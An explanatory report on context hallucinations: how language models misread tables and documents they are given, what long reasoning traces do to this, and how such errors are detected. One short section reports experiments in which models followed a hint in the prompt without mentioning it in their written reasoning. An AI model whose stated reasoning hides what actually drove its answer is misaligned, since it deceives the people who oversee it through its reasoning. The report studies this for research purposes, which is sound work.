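# How language models misstate the tables and documents they are given, and what long self-reflection does to it

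## What it means for a model to misread its source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to text. Users often give them material to work from, such as a spreadsheet to total, a contract to summarise or trial reports to compare. The models sometimes misstate this material, even though all of it is in their input. These errors are easy to miss because the surrounding prose is fluent and most of the figures are right.

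Take a small invented table of a company's four shops, with sales in thousands of euros.

| Shop | Region | Sales 2024 | Sales 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Street | North | 410 | 450 |
| Brook Lane | South | 380 | 365 |
| Canal Road | North | 290 | 320 |
| Dock Square | North | 150 | 180 |

What did the northern shops sell in 2025, taken together? The correct answer is 950, the sum of 450, 320 and 180.

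A model that answers 910 has taken Alder Street's figure from the 2024 column, 410 instead of 450, and added correctly. One that answers 770 has skipped the row for Dock Square. A model that answers 1,010 might explain that northern online orders brought in another 60, although the table has no entry for online orders.

*HAD* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection, calls these contradiction with input content, information omission and baseless information. Omission is an error only when the task calls for a complete account. If someone asks only for Alder Street's sales, leaving out Dock Square is not an error. Reading the wrong column of a table or skipping a row counts as a data referencing error.

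### Faithful to the source, true of the world

The supplied context is the table, document or conversation in the model's input. A context hallucination is a statement about the supplied context that it contradicts or does not support. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied context, and factuality is agreement with the world.

A faithful answer is usually also true, but not when the source is wrong. Suppose a clerk typed 450 for Alder Street when the till records show 540. The faithful answer to the question is still 950, even though it is false. A model that gave the true total, 1,040, would be unfaithful to the table.

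The distinction is older than today's chatbots. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark every unsupported stretch of text in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan the former mayor, which garbles material from the article (an "intrinsic" hallucination). Another dated the election to 2016, which the article doesn't mention (an "extrinsic" hallucination). That year was correct, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. The summarisers were small systems that nobody would use now, so the percentage is out of date, but researchers still use the categories.

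Maynez and colleagues thought that adding true information that is not in the source was acceptable if it made for a better summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. That seems sensible for a sports report, but less so for the shop table, since a reader who wants the table's total cannot tell a true 60 from an invented one.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the disagreement into symbols. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R contains enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts it. Then:

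- the answer fails on faithfulness if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c;
- the answer fails on factual correctness if, for at least one claim c, either R ⊨ ¬c or c is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

A correct answer with a true extra detail fails the first test but passes the second. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and compared them with the verdicts of seven judge models, which score other models' output. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the human labels when its instructions used the second test instead of the first.

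Both formulas check only the claims in an answer, so neither detects when the answer leaves out part of a table. If the user asks for the 2025 sales of every northern shop and the model answers "Alder Street 450, Canal Road 320", both claims are fully supported, but Dock Square is missing. The second formula also counts any contradiction of R as a factual error. This is reasonable when R is a vetted quiz answer but wrong when R is the clerk's spreadsheet, which may itself contain errors.

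Some tests deliberately use false sources. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write passages with fabricated evidence for wrong answers to about 1,000 school science questions, for instance that wood is magnetic. The instructions told the tested models to use only the passage, so the false answer counted as correct. In another part of the test, the passage lacked the answer and the faithful reply was "unknown". Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter open model, got 75.8% right on the original passages and 7.4% after the evidence was removed. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the test shows that a model can be good at finding answers and still fail to report when there is none.

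Faithfulness is also not always what a user should want. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions with the trial reports that answer them, and replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as heroin. The nine models tested, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "Uncertain" but mostly reported the altered results at face value. These answers are faithful by the definition above, but they would alarm a doctor. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the replacements raised the average share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

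### Tests of memory measure something else

Anyone who looks up a model's "hallucination rate" may well find a number that has nothing to do with supplied documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, put 6,000 questions to models with no context and no tools. The test measures what a model can recall, and whether it declines to answer when it cannot. A grading model sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and then:

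hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22%. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. That rate does not measure whether Gemini 4 Argon would take 410 or 450 from the shop table.

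A model that answers better than another from a supplied document can do worse from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested the same models on long answers that had to be based on a supplied document and on factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored higher than OpenAI's o3 with a document (58.3% to 36.2%) but lower from memory (16.0% to 57.1%).

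Papers use the terms for these two abilities inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues call both abilities "factuality". Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which also covers both. *FaithEval* defines the two terms in its introduction and swaps them a page later. The only safe way to tell which ability a paper measured is to check what it compared the output with.

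### The other meaning of "faithful"

Papers on reasoning use "faithful" in a different sense. They call the reasoning a model writes before its answer faithful if it shows how the model really reached that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint at the answer into the prompt. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and as unfaithful when some of that information can go straight from prompt to answer.

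Reasoning can be faithful in one sense and not the other. Reasoning that copies 410 for Alder Street and arrives at 910 misstates the table, but it may accurately record how the model got to 910. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its judge model that reasoning with a mistaken intermediate step can still count as faithful if the mistake was a genuine part of the process. Conversely, a model might quote every cell correctly but take its answer of 950 from a hint elsewhere in the prompt. From here on, this report uses "faithful" only to mean true to the supplied context.

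### Tokens and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. A table supplied as text becomes one long line of tokens, with separators where the cell borders were. For any such sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) likewise defines a transformer, the standard design, as a model that gives a probability distribution for a context. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this once for each token in the answer.

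Attention is how earlier tokens influence the next one. At each position, the network assigns weights to the positions before it and draws in information from each in proportion to its weight. It does this many times in parallel in every layer. To produce Alder Street's 2025 figure, the network has to put enough weight on the cell with 450 rather than the 410 beside it. Ordinary generation has no separate copying step like a spreadsheet's cell reference, so 450 has to come out as the most probable continuation.

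The model's own output also becomes part of the sequence. Once it has written that Alder Street sold 410 in 2025, everything it writes afterward depends on that sentence as well as on the table. Attention can still reach the correct figure of 450 in the table, but the sequence now contains two figures for the same thing, and the wrong one is closer to the text the model is writing.

### Reasoning traces and reflection

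A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate reasoning T and an answer A. They see no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and earlier chat models, only a difference in training. The reasoning trace T is therefore ordinary generated text, and its contents become part of what the model works from.

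An invented trace for the shop question might run like this:

> I need the northern shops in 2025. Alder Street is North, 410. Canal Road is North, 320. Dock Square is North, 180. The sum is 910. Wait, have I got all the northern shops? Brook Lane is South, so yes, there are three. Wait, let me check the addition. 410 plus 320 is 730, plus 180 is 910. The answer is 910.

It contains two reflections, passages that go back over an earlier step, and both open with "Wait", as is typical. The first rechecks the Region column and confirms that three shops qualify. The second redoes the sum. Both checks are sound, but the answer is still wrong because neither rechecks the column that the 410 came from. A third reflection might check that column and reach 950, or it might add the same three numbers again. Excessive reflection is reflection that continues after it has stopped correcting anything.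 *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep generating long after they have settled on an answer.

A reasoning trace can misstate the source even when the answer is right. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, used a judge model to check traces and answers on questions about news articles. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its traces were free of unfaithful sentences. This measure is strict, since one unfaithful sentence disqualifies a whole trace and many such sentences hardly matter to the answer. When the judge counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39% of traces passed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three figures were 92%, 28% and 53%, in the same order. Nie and colleagues made this comparison only on these two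 very small models, so it doesn't show how often the traces of leading models go wrong.

The length of a trace depends partly on the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a user or developer allows or tells the model to do. Some systems measure this budget in tokens, and others offer effort levels from low to max. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at max effort, used 27,000 output tokens per task on the firm's general Intelligence Index, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Those counts include both reasoning and answers. If a model wrote even 27,000 tokens about the four shops, the table of perhaps a hundred tokens would make up less than half a percent of the text in its context.

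## Wrong and missing values when models read tables

In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of data referencing errors. They tested nine open models, most of them small, on questions about tables and used a judge model to look for misread cells anywhere in each response, including the reasoning trace. Earlier evidence was limited. For instance, Xuanliang Zhang and colleagues had examined 50 responses from a single 8-billion-parameter model and attributed more than 80% of its errors to locating or citing the wrong content.

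### Incorrect citation and omitted information

One of the two types of error that Yang and colleagues distinguish is the incorrect citation, in which the model takes a value from the wrong row or column, misquotes a value or makes one up. In one example, the model was given a table of acting prizes, with columns for the year, organisation and award, and was asked which award came next after 2008. It found the right row, 2010, but answered with the organisation, "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", instead of the award, Best Supporting Actress.

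Omitted information means that the response leaves out part of a set the task requires. For example, one model went through a table row by row to count the festivals held in October. It moved straight from a festival dated 17 and 20 October to one on 11 November, skipping Toronto After Dark on 23 October.

In the shop table, the 410 and the invented 60 are incorrect citations, and the missing Dock Square is an omission.

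Models easily make such mistakes with tables because tables are dense and their cells look alike. Often only a number's position shows what it means. To find which country's GDP grew fastest between 2020 and 2022, a model has to match several year columns in every row, and it can get any of these matches wrong. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models pay too little attention to the table. In preliminary experiments, they increased a model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, and it made fewer errors afterward. They did not have the resources to test this at scale.

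### How the judge model finds the errors

Reasoning traces can be very long, so Yang and colleagues split each response at every "Wait" and gave the segments one at a time to a judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025. They instructed it to check that every value copied from the table exists and belongs to the right row and column. If a segment was meant to list all the rows, or all the rows that meet some condition, the judge also had to check whether any were missing. They told it to ignore mistakes in arithmetic or logic.

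The judge also received the correct answer to the question, because without it even a strong model could be misled by a confident response. One table listed Winter Olympic medals by country, and the Soviet Union's row began with "\*7\*" golds and 3 silvers. A model looking for the country with the most silvers read the 7 as silver and named the Soviet Union. When Sonnet 3.7 judged this response without the correct answer, it marked every figure in the list as correct and passed the response. Given the answer, it noticed that the 7 came from the gold column and that Sweden led with 4 silvers.

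Three PhD-level annotators reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and on average agreed with 92.67% of them. That agreement is high, but the 100 came from a collection with equal numbers of faulty and clean segments. Errors are rarer in ordinary output, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags there. If the judge wrongly flagged just 3% of clean responses, false alarms would account for about half of the lowest error rate in the study, 5.71%. Yang and colleagues do not say how the judge's mistakes divided between false alarms and missed errors. Differences between models, at least large ones, are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

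### Three ratios and a thousand answers

Yang and colleagues report three ratios alongside ordinary accuracy:

- error rate = responses with at least one referencing error ÷ all responses
- correct-in-error ratio = responses with an error and a right final answer ÷ all responses with an error
- error-in-incorrect ratio = responses with an error and a wrong final answer ÷ all responses with a wrong final answer

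Of every 1,000 answers that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, gives on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, about 771 are right and 229 are wrong. About 140 of the 1,000 contain at least one referencing error (an error rate of 14.04%). About 66 of those 140 still end in the right answer (a correct-in-error ratio of 46.89%). The other 75 or so are wrong, and they make up about a third of all the wrong answers (32.63%).

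Checking only the final answers would miss the errors in those 66 responses. Some of those errors would be harmless. On SciTab, where the model judges whether a claim about a scientific table is true or false, 65.57% of the responses with an error still reached the right answer. One SciTab table compared methods of scoring machine translation, with a column for each language pair. For Turkish to English, Qwen3-8B gave one method's score as 0.704 instead of 0.714 and another's as 0.744 instead of 0.762. Both wrong numbers came from the next column, for Chinese to English. The model gave the best method's score correctly, as 0.763, so it still correctly concluded that this method scored highest. But the other two scores would be wrong in any report that copied them.

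The error rate is the share of responses with at least one error, so a response with one error counts the same as a response with ten. Longer traces have more chances to include an error. The judge evaluates each segment separately, so an error counts even if the model corrects it after the next "Wait".

### Did the misreading cause the wrong answer?

In the same thousand answers, about 53% of those with a referencing error are wrong, compared with about 18% of those without. The misreadings may not account for the whole difference, because a cluttered table or a complicated question can lead to both misreadings and unrelated mistakes in reasoning. An answer may also contain a harmless misquote but be wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that the error-in-incorrect ratio is not the share of wrong answers that referencing errors caused.

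Work on other subjects suggests that the warning matters. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how each step in a reasoning trace builds on earlier ones. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, about 89% of the faulty steps played no part in deriving the final answer. The share is probably lower for tables, because a model can try an approach to a competition problem and drop it, but skipping a row while counting usually makes the total wrong. A better way to test whether errors in the trace cause wrong answers is to remove them and see whether accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues also did this, and their results appear under the remedies.

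### How much the rate varies

All the figures below are for WikiTableQuestions, with the tables supplied as JSON, a common data format.

| Model | Right answers | Responses with an error | Wrong answers that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38% | 5.71% | 16.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14% | 14.04% | 32.63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.69% | 16.18% | 35.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.32% | 17.56% | 23.60% |
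| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10% | 19.29% | 52.41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76% | 35.52% | 56.35% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.78% | 37.96% | 60.45% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 46.04% | 66.61% |
| Llama4-Scout | 55.71% | 46.48% | 72.77% |

Larger models make fewer errors within the Qwen3 family, but size doesn't reliably predict error rates across families. Distill-Qwen-7B, an older Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, is almost as large as Qwen3-8B but has more than three times its error rate. Meta's Llama4-Scout has the highest rate, although it uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Yang and colleagues ran a version compressed to four-bit numbers, which may have raised its error rate.

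Writing out a long reasoning trace does not reliably prevent these errors either. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest error rate of all the models, but Distill-Qwen-7B had the second highest. A model that makes an error often repeats it when it rechecks, as a later section describes.

The error rate also varied by task. Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 10.55% on TableBench, a mixed set of table questions, 14.06% on SciTab, and 18.45% on ToTTo, which asks for a written description of a table. On FinQA, which uses company financial reports, the rate was 33.57%. Financial tables often repeat the same items for several years, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one. The way errors were measured might also explain part of the higher rate. FinQA questions can depend on the text around a table, and the judge's prompt has no separate place for that text, so the judge may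 have flagged some figures that the model had correctly taken from it.

Training on table tasks did not reduce the rate of referencing errors. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on table datasets, which raised accuracy from 43.32% to 76.10%, while the referencing error rate went from 17.56% to 19.29%. The ratios imply that, per 1,000 questions, wrong answers without a referencing error fell from about 433 to 114, while wrong answers with one fell only from about 134 to 125. Almost all of the gain in accuracy therefore came from fixing other problems. Some of it may just reflect tidier answers, since Yang and colleagues scored accuracy by matching text strings.

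### Does the format of the table matter?

Tables supplied as text come in several formats. CSV separates the values with commas, Markdown puts vertical bars between them, and HTML surrounds each cell with tags. Qwen3-8B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions was somewhat higher with CSV (17.54%) than with Markdown (14.34%) or JSON (14.04%), while its accuracy stayed between 75.94% and 77.26%. Switching formats made far less difference than switching models.

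A table can be written as JSON in several layouts. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) examines one that repeats the column names in every row. The repetition helped models look up single values but made it harder for them to work through many rows in order, because each row was longer. Yang and colleagues seem to have used a different layout, since their judge quotes a row from it as a bare list of values.

The choice of table format makes little difference to stronger models. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked models the same 700 questions with the tables in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. (Both scores are low partly because half the questions were chosen from ones these two models had often got wrong.) *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) likewise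 reports that results with Markdown and HTML typically differ by 1% to 2%. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), where AI agents answer questions from a large collection of documents, 7 of 11 agents did better with HTML, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. No format seems to be best for every model, so anyone who cares about a few points would need to test their own model.

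The order of the cells can matter much more. Most formats write a table row by row. In the shop table, that gives "Alder Street, North, 410, 450", which keeps each shop's data together. But the column names are only at the top, so the model has to work out that the fourth value is for 2025. Writing the table column by column gives "Sales 2025: 450, 365, 320, 180". This puts the label beside its values, but the shop names are elsewhere, so the model has to match each value to its shop by position.

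*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) compared writing tables out row by row with writing them column by column. It used made-up tables of 256 cells, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. The models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return the value from another column, without explaining their answer. The three models were small ones, two Qwen models with 3 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. Row by row was better by 42 to 54 percentage points on the tallest tables, and column by column was better by 35 to 59 points on the widest.

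Most of the wrong answers were values from other cells in the table. With the widest tables written row by row, the Qwen model trained for coding took its answer from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4%. With the tallest tables written column by column, it picked the right column 77% of the time and the right row 7%. In both cases, the model was much better at finding the row or column whose cells were kept together in the text. This would explain the mistake with the acting prizes, where the model had the right year but the wrong column.

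Larger models also mix up columns more often than rows. *ViTaB-A* (2026) tests whether models can cite the table cells behind an answer. With tables in Markdown or as images, the models cited the right row about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the right column.

Ahsan and colleagues found the reverse, but their result reflects counting conventions more than misreading. When asked for a column or row by its number in a table image, GPT-5.2 returned the right column more than 93% of the time and the right row at most about 5% of the time. The row numbering starts from zero and leaves out the header, so a model that counts the header, or starts from one, gets every row wrong.

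Not every model misreads wide tables. In an experiment from *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), the answer was in one column of a CSV table, among up to 60 irrelevant ones. The language model copied the answer almost perfectly at most of the widths tested. This task was easier than the one Ma and colleagues set, because the answer was in the same column in every row, including the worked examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that other models would score as low as they found.

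### Larger models, larger tables and scans

Yang and colleagues measured error rates in open models that were far from the strongest even when the study appeared, and their tables were mostly short. *TableRoute* (2026) reports that the average table in WikiTableQuestions and TableBench is under 1,000 tokens. The tests of leading models described below score final answers and don't check reasoning traces for referencing errors. Their error rates therefore include arithmetic mistakes and miss any misreading that didn't make the answer wrong.

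*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to pure reading. The researchers blanked out a number in a sentence from a large American company's annual report and asked models to recover it from the report's tables. The reports had 15 to 19 tables on average. Human annotators identified 212 numbers that the model only had to look up in a single cell. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 96.7% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 96.2% and GPT-4.1 93.9%. Qwen3-8B recovered only 24.5%, so a small model that does fairly well on short Wikipedia tables can fail badly on a long report.

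Many of the failures in *FAITH* were errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Fixing these alone would have raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the main set of questions from 37.0% to 57.7%. A reader might notice that $150 is too low for a company's revenue, but an automated process might pass the figure on to the next program without catching the error.

Accuracy falls on large spreadsheets. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) gave ten model configurations spreadsheets of private equity investments as comma-separated text, with questions ranging from one company's value to the median debt ratio across all funds. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 82.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 with reasoning at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning at 80.2%. The ten averaged 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which had 152 companies in 8 funds. The averages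 include GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored zero on six of the 24 files because they did not fit into its context, so the drop for the best models was probably smaller. The models also had to do sums and averages without a calculator, so they could read every value correctly and still get a total wrong. Any number within 5% of the truth could pass, so a slightly misread value could count as correct.

*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of tables. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off scored 73.0% on simple tables and 68.9% on long ones, but the questions differed between the two groups, so length may not explain all of the gap. On the same test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.0% with reasoning, about twice the 43.8% scored by its version without reasoning.

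Those images were computer-generated, whereas *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 402 real screenshots, scans and photographs from the web, including train timetables, medical reports and price lists, with 928 questions about them. Of 21 models, only Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half correctly, with 67.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%. For nearly all the models analysed, most failures came from looking in the wrong place or misreading a cell, and fewer came from the reasoning that followed. In an example from *MERIT* (2026), a model reading an image of a table missed the row for the Discovery Channel and concluded that the table did not list the value it needed.

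Only 43 questions in *WildTableBench* depend on a single cell. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.7% of these correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 65.1%. Huang and colleagues also ran 2,489 single-cell lookups on 50 spreadsheet images. The models were generally most accurate near the top left and got worse towards the bottom right, although several improved slightly in the last row.

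## Unsupported statements about documents, and how they are detected

A reader can check a figure copied from a table by finding the right cell. A sentence in a summary is harder to check because it may merge several passages, reword them or draw a conclusion from them. A misread table usually yields a real value from the wrong place, while a faulty summary more often adds something that the document does not contain. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had two annotators label 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. About 15% of the sentences were unfaithful, and most of those (12% of all sentences) were unsupported additions rather than contradictions. The documents came from a collection chosen for its difficulty, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

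### Contradictions, inventions and true additions

In one article in that study, José Aldo was to defend his featherweight title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. In a summary, this became McGregor's eighth defence, which contradicts the article. The error is much like taking a value from the wrong row of a table.

Another article said that five holes-in-one in a day of golf equalled a record, and that Camilo Villegas scored two of them. A summary said that Villegas tied the record with two holes-in-one. Every part of that sentence comes from the article, but the article doesn't support the sentence as a whole, because the record was for the day's total.

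The same article mentioned that Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and a summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. That is true, but a reader has to know from elsewhere that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues use the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that the document does not entail by itself but does entail when combined with knowledge of the world. About 9% of the sentences fell into this group, so a model's error rate can change a great deal depending on whether true additions count as errors.

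Even experts disagree about these cases. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators marked errors in 750 summaries that ten models wrote from 75 passages. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells hallucination detection. They called an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept it. "Questionable" meant that the verdict might depend on who was asked, and "unwanted" covered contradictions and unsupported additions that were not benign.

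Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.749 when they compared only "consistent" and "unwanted" summaries. It fell to 0.679 when they added "benign" as a third category, and to 0.582 when they merged "benign" with "consistent" and added "questionable" instead. They calculated these figures after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before the discussion, agreement could be as low as 0.

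The models' ranking also depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. Counting benign and questionable hallucinations as well raised its rate to 83% and dropped it to seventh.

### Entailment classifiers and trained scorers

Early detectors relied on entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. An entailment classifier takes the document and a sentence from the summary, and labels the sentence as supported by the document, contradicted by it, or neither. As Valjakka and colleagues point out, such a classifier can't tell whether information added to the summary is true or false, because it looks only at the two texts. If the document doesn't say how many times a golfer won the Masters, the correct number, six, and an invented seven would both count as unsupported.

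Trained scorers return a number instead of a label. The best known is Vectara's HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. It takes a document and a summary and gives a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version has 110 million parameters, so it can score thousands of summaries with little compute.

Detectors of this kind often let errors through. Bao and colleagues analysed 13 detectors, including some judge models, and for nine of them more than 70% of the detector's mistakes were unwanted hallucinations passed as consistent. Trained scorers can also do worse on newer text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of clean ones passed, so guessing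 scores 50%. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software fetches documents for a model to answer from.) The open HHEM scored 76.6% on summaries by small, older systems. It scored 64.4% on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of outputs by GPT-4 and other chat models of its time, even though its training had included other RAGTruth examples.

Larger trained scorers do better. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give a verdict and explain it. During training, an explanation earned a reward if it led another, untrained model to the right verdict. Across 12 collections of claims, FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Macro-F1 balances missed errors against false alarms and gives both verdicts equal weight. Checking 1,200 claims cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

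### Splitting a summary into atomic facts

In another method, a language model rewrites the summary as a list of atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim. A classifier or judge model then checks each fact against the document. The resulting list of verdicts shows the user where the error is.

Splitting can go wrong. Malin and colleagues note that fact extraction may miss complex information. A fact such as "He won it six times" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is and what he won, so some systems first rewrite each sentence to stand alone. Splitting can also hide an error in how facts are connected. If the golf summary is split into "Villegas scored two holes-in-one" and "a record was tied", the article supports both, and the false connection between them is never checked.

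Whether splitting a text into separate claims helps depends on the detector and the text. On FaithBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 52% to 56% when it judged whole summaries, and 62% when a tool called RAGAS split them first. Tamber and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o. Averaged over four collections, it scored 77.4% on whole summaries with its best prompt and 73.0% on separate claims. Si and colleagues found that splitting changed the scores of ten detectors by at most half a point, but their test items were already single claims.

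### One error, several rates

Suppose the company with the four shops publishes an annual report, and a model summarises it in five sentences containing 20 atomic facts. The report contains 19 of them. The other, that Alder Street is near the railway station, is true but not in the report. The summary's result on a test depends on what the test counts.

| What the test counts | Result |
|---|---|
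| Supported facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Faithful sentences | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Hallucinated summaries | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Hallucinated summaries, if true additions are acceptable | 0 of 1 (0%) |

A model that scores 95% on atomic facts can still hallucinate in a large share of its summaries. If each fact had a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 64% of 20-fact summaries and 40% of 10-fact summaries would contain at least one unsupported fact. Length therefore matters for summaries, as it does for reasoning traces, and *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that faithfulness falls as responses get longer.

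Comparing an error rate per sentence directly with one per summary can be misleading. In a study by Ding and colleagues, human annotators found errors in about 6% of GPT-5's sentences, while HHEM flagged more than 10% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. The summaries in the first study averaged about five sentences, so if errors were independent, a 6% rate per sentence would affect about 27% of summaries. Neither rate can be converted into the other, because the two tests also used different documents and different methods of finding errors.

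### Judge models and FaithJudge

A judge model receives the document, the summary and instructions on what counts as an error. It writes a verdict, often with a reason and the faulty passage. Judges need no special training, but they tend to accept additions that happen to be true. The judges that Ding and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, mostly classed Out-Dependent sentences as supported by the document, even though the prompt defined the category.

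Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge annotated examples. The prompt for each new summary also contains other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them, the type of each error and the related source passage. FaithBench has ten summaries of every article, so the researchers could show the judge nine and test it on the tenth.

As the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with the examples, compared with at most 68.8% without them. With the examples, it flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. The 84.0% excludes borderline cases, where its verdicts were much more divided. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the other 50.

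However, FaithJudge needs human labels for each article. This works for a leaderboard, which can give every new model the same articles, but not for someone who has just received a contract.

### Signals inside the model

The methods so far look only at text. Others examine the model's internal computations as it writes, on the theory that an unsupported statement draws less on the document. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, built a detector of this type, which works as follows:

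1. For each token of the answer, it traces the computation backward through the network and calculates how much each earlier token contributed.
2. It divides the document and the answer into fragments, roughly sentences, and keeps only the contributions of words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and names.
3. It links each fragment of the answer to the earlier fragments that contributed most, whether these are in the document or in the answer itself.
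4. A small trained classifier reads each fragment together with its linked fragments and decides whether it is a hallucination.
5. If the share of bad fragments exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector flags the whole answer.

Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated fragments depended more on what the model had already written and less on the document. They suggest that the model generates these fragments as if they were connecting text, which mainly has to fit the preceding words, when it should draw on the source.

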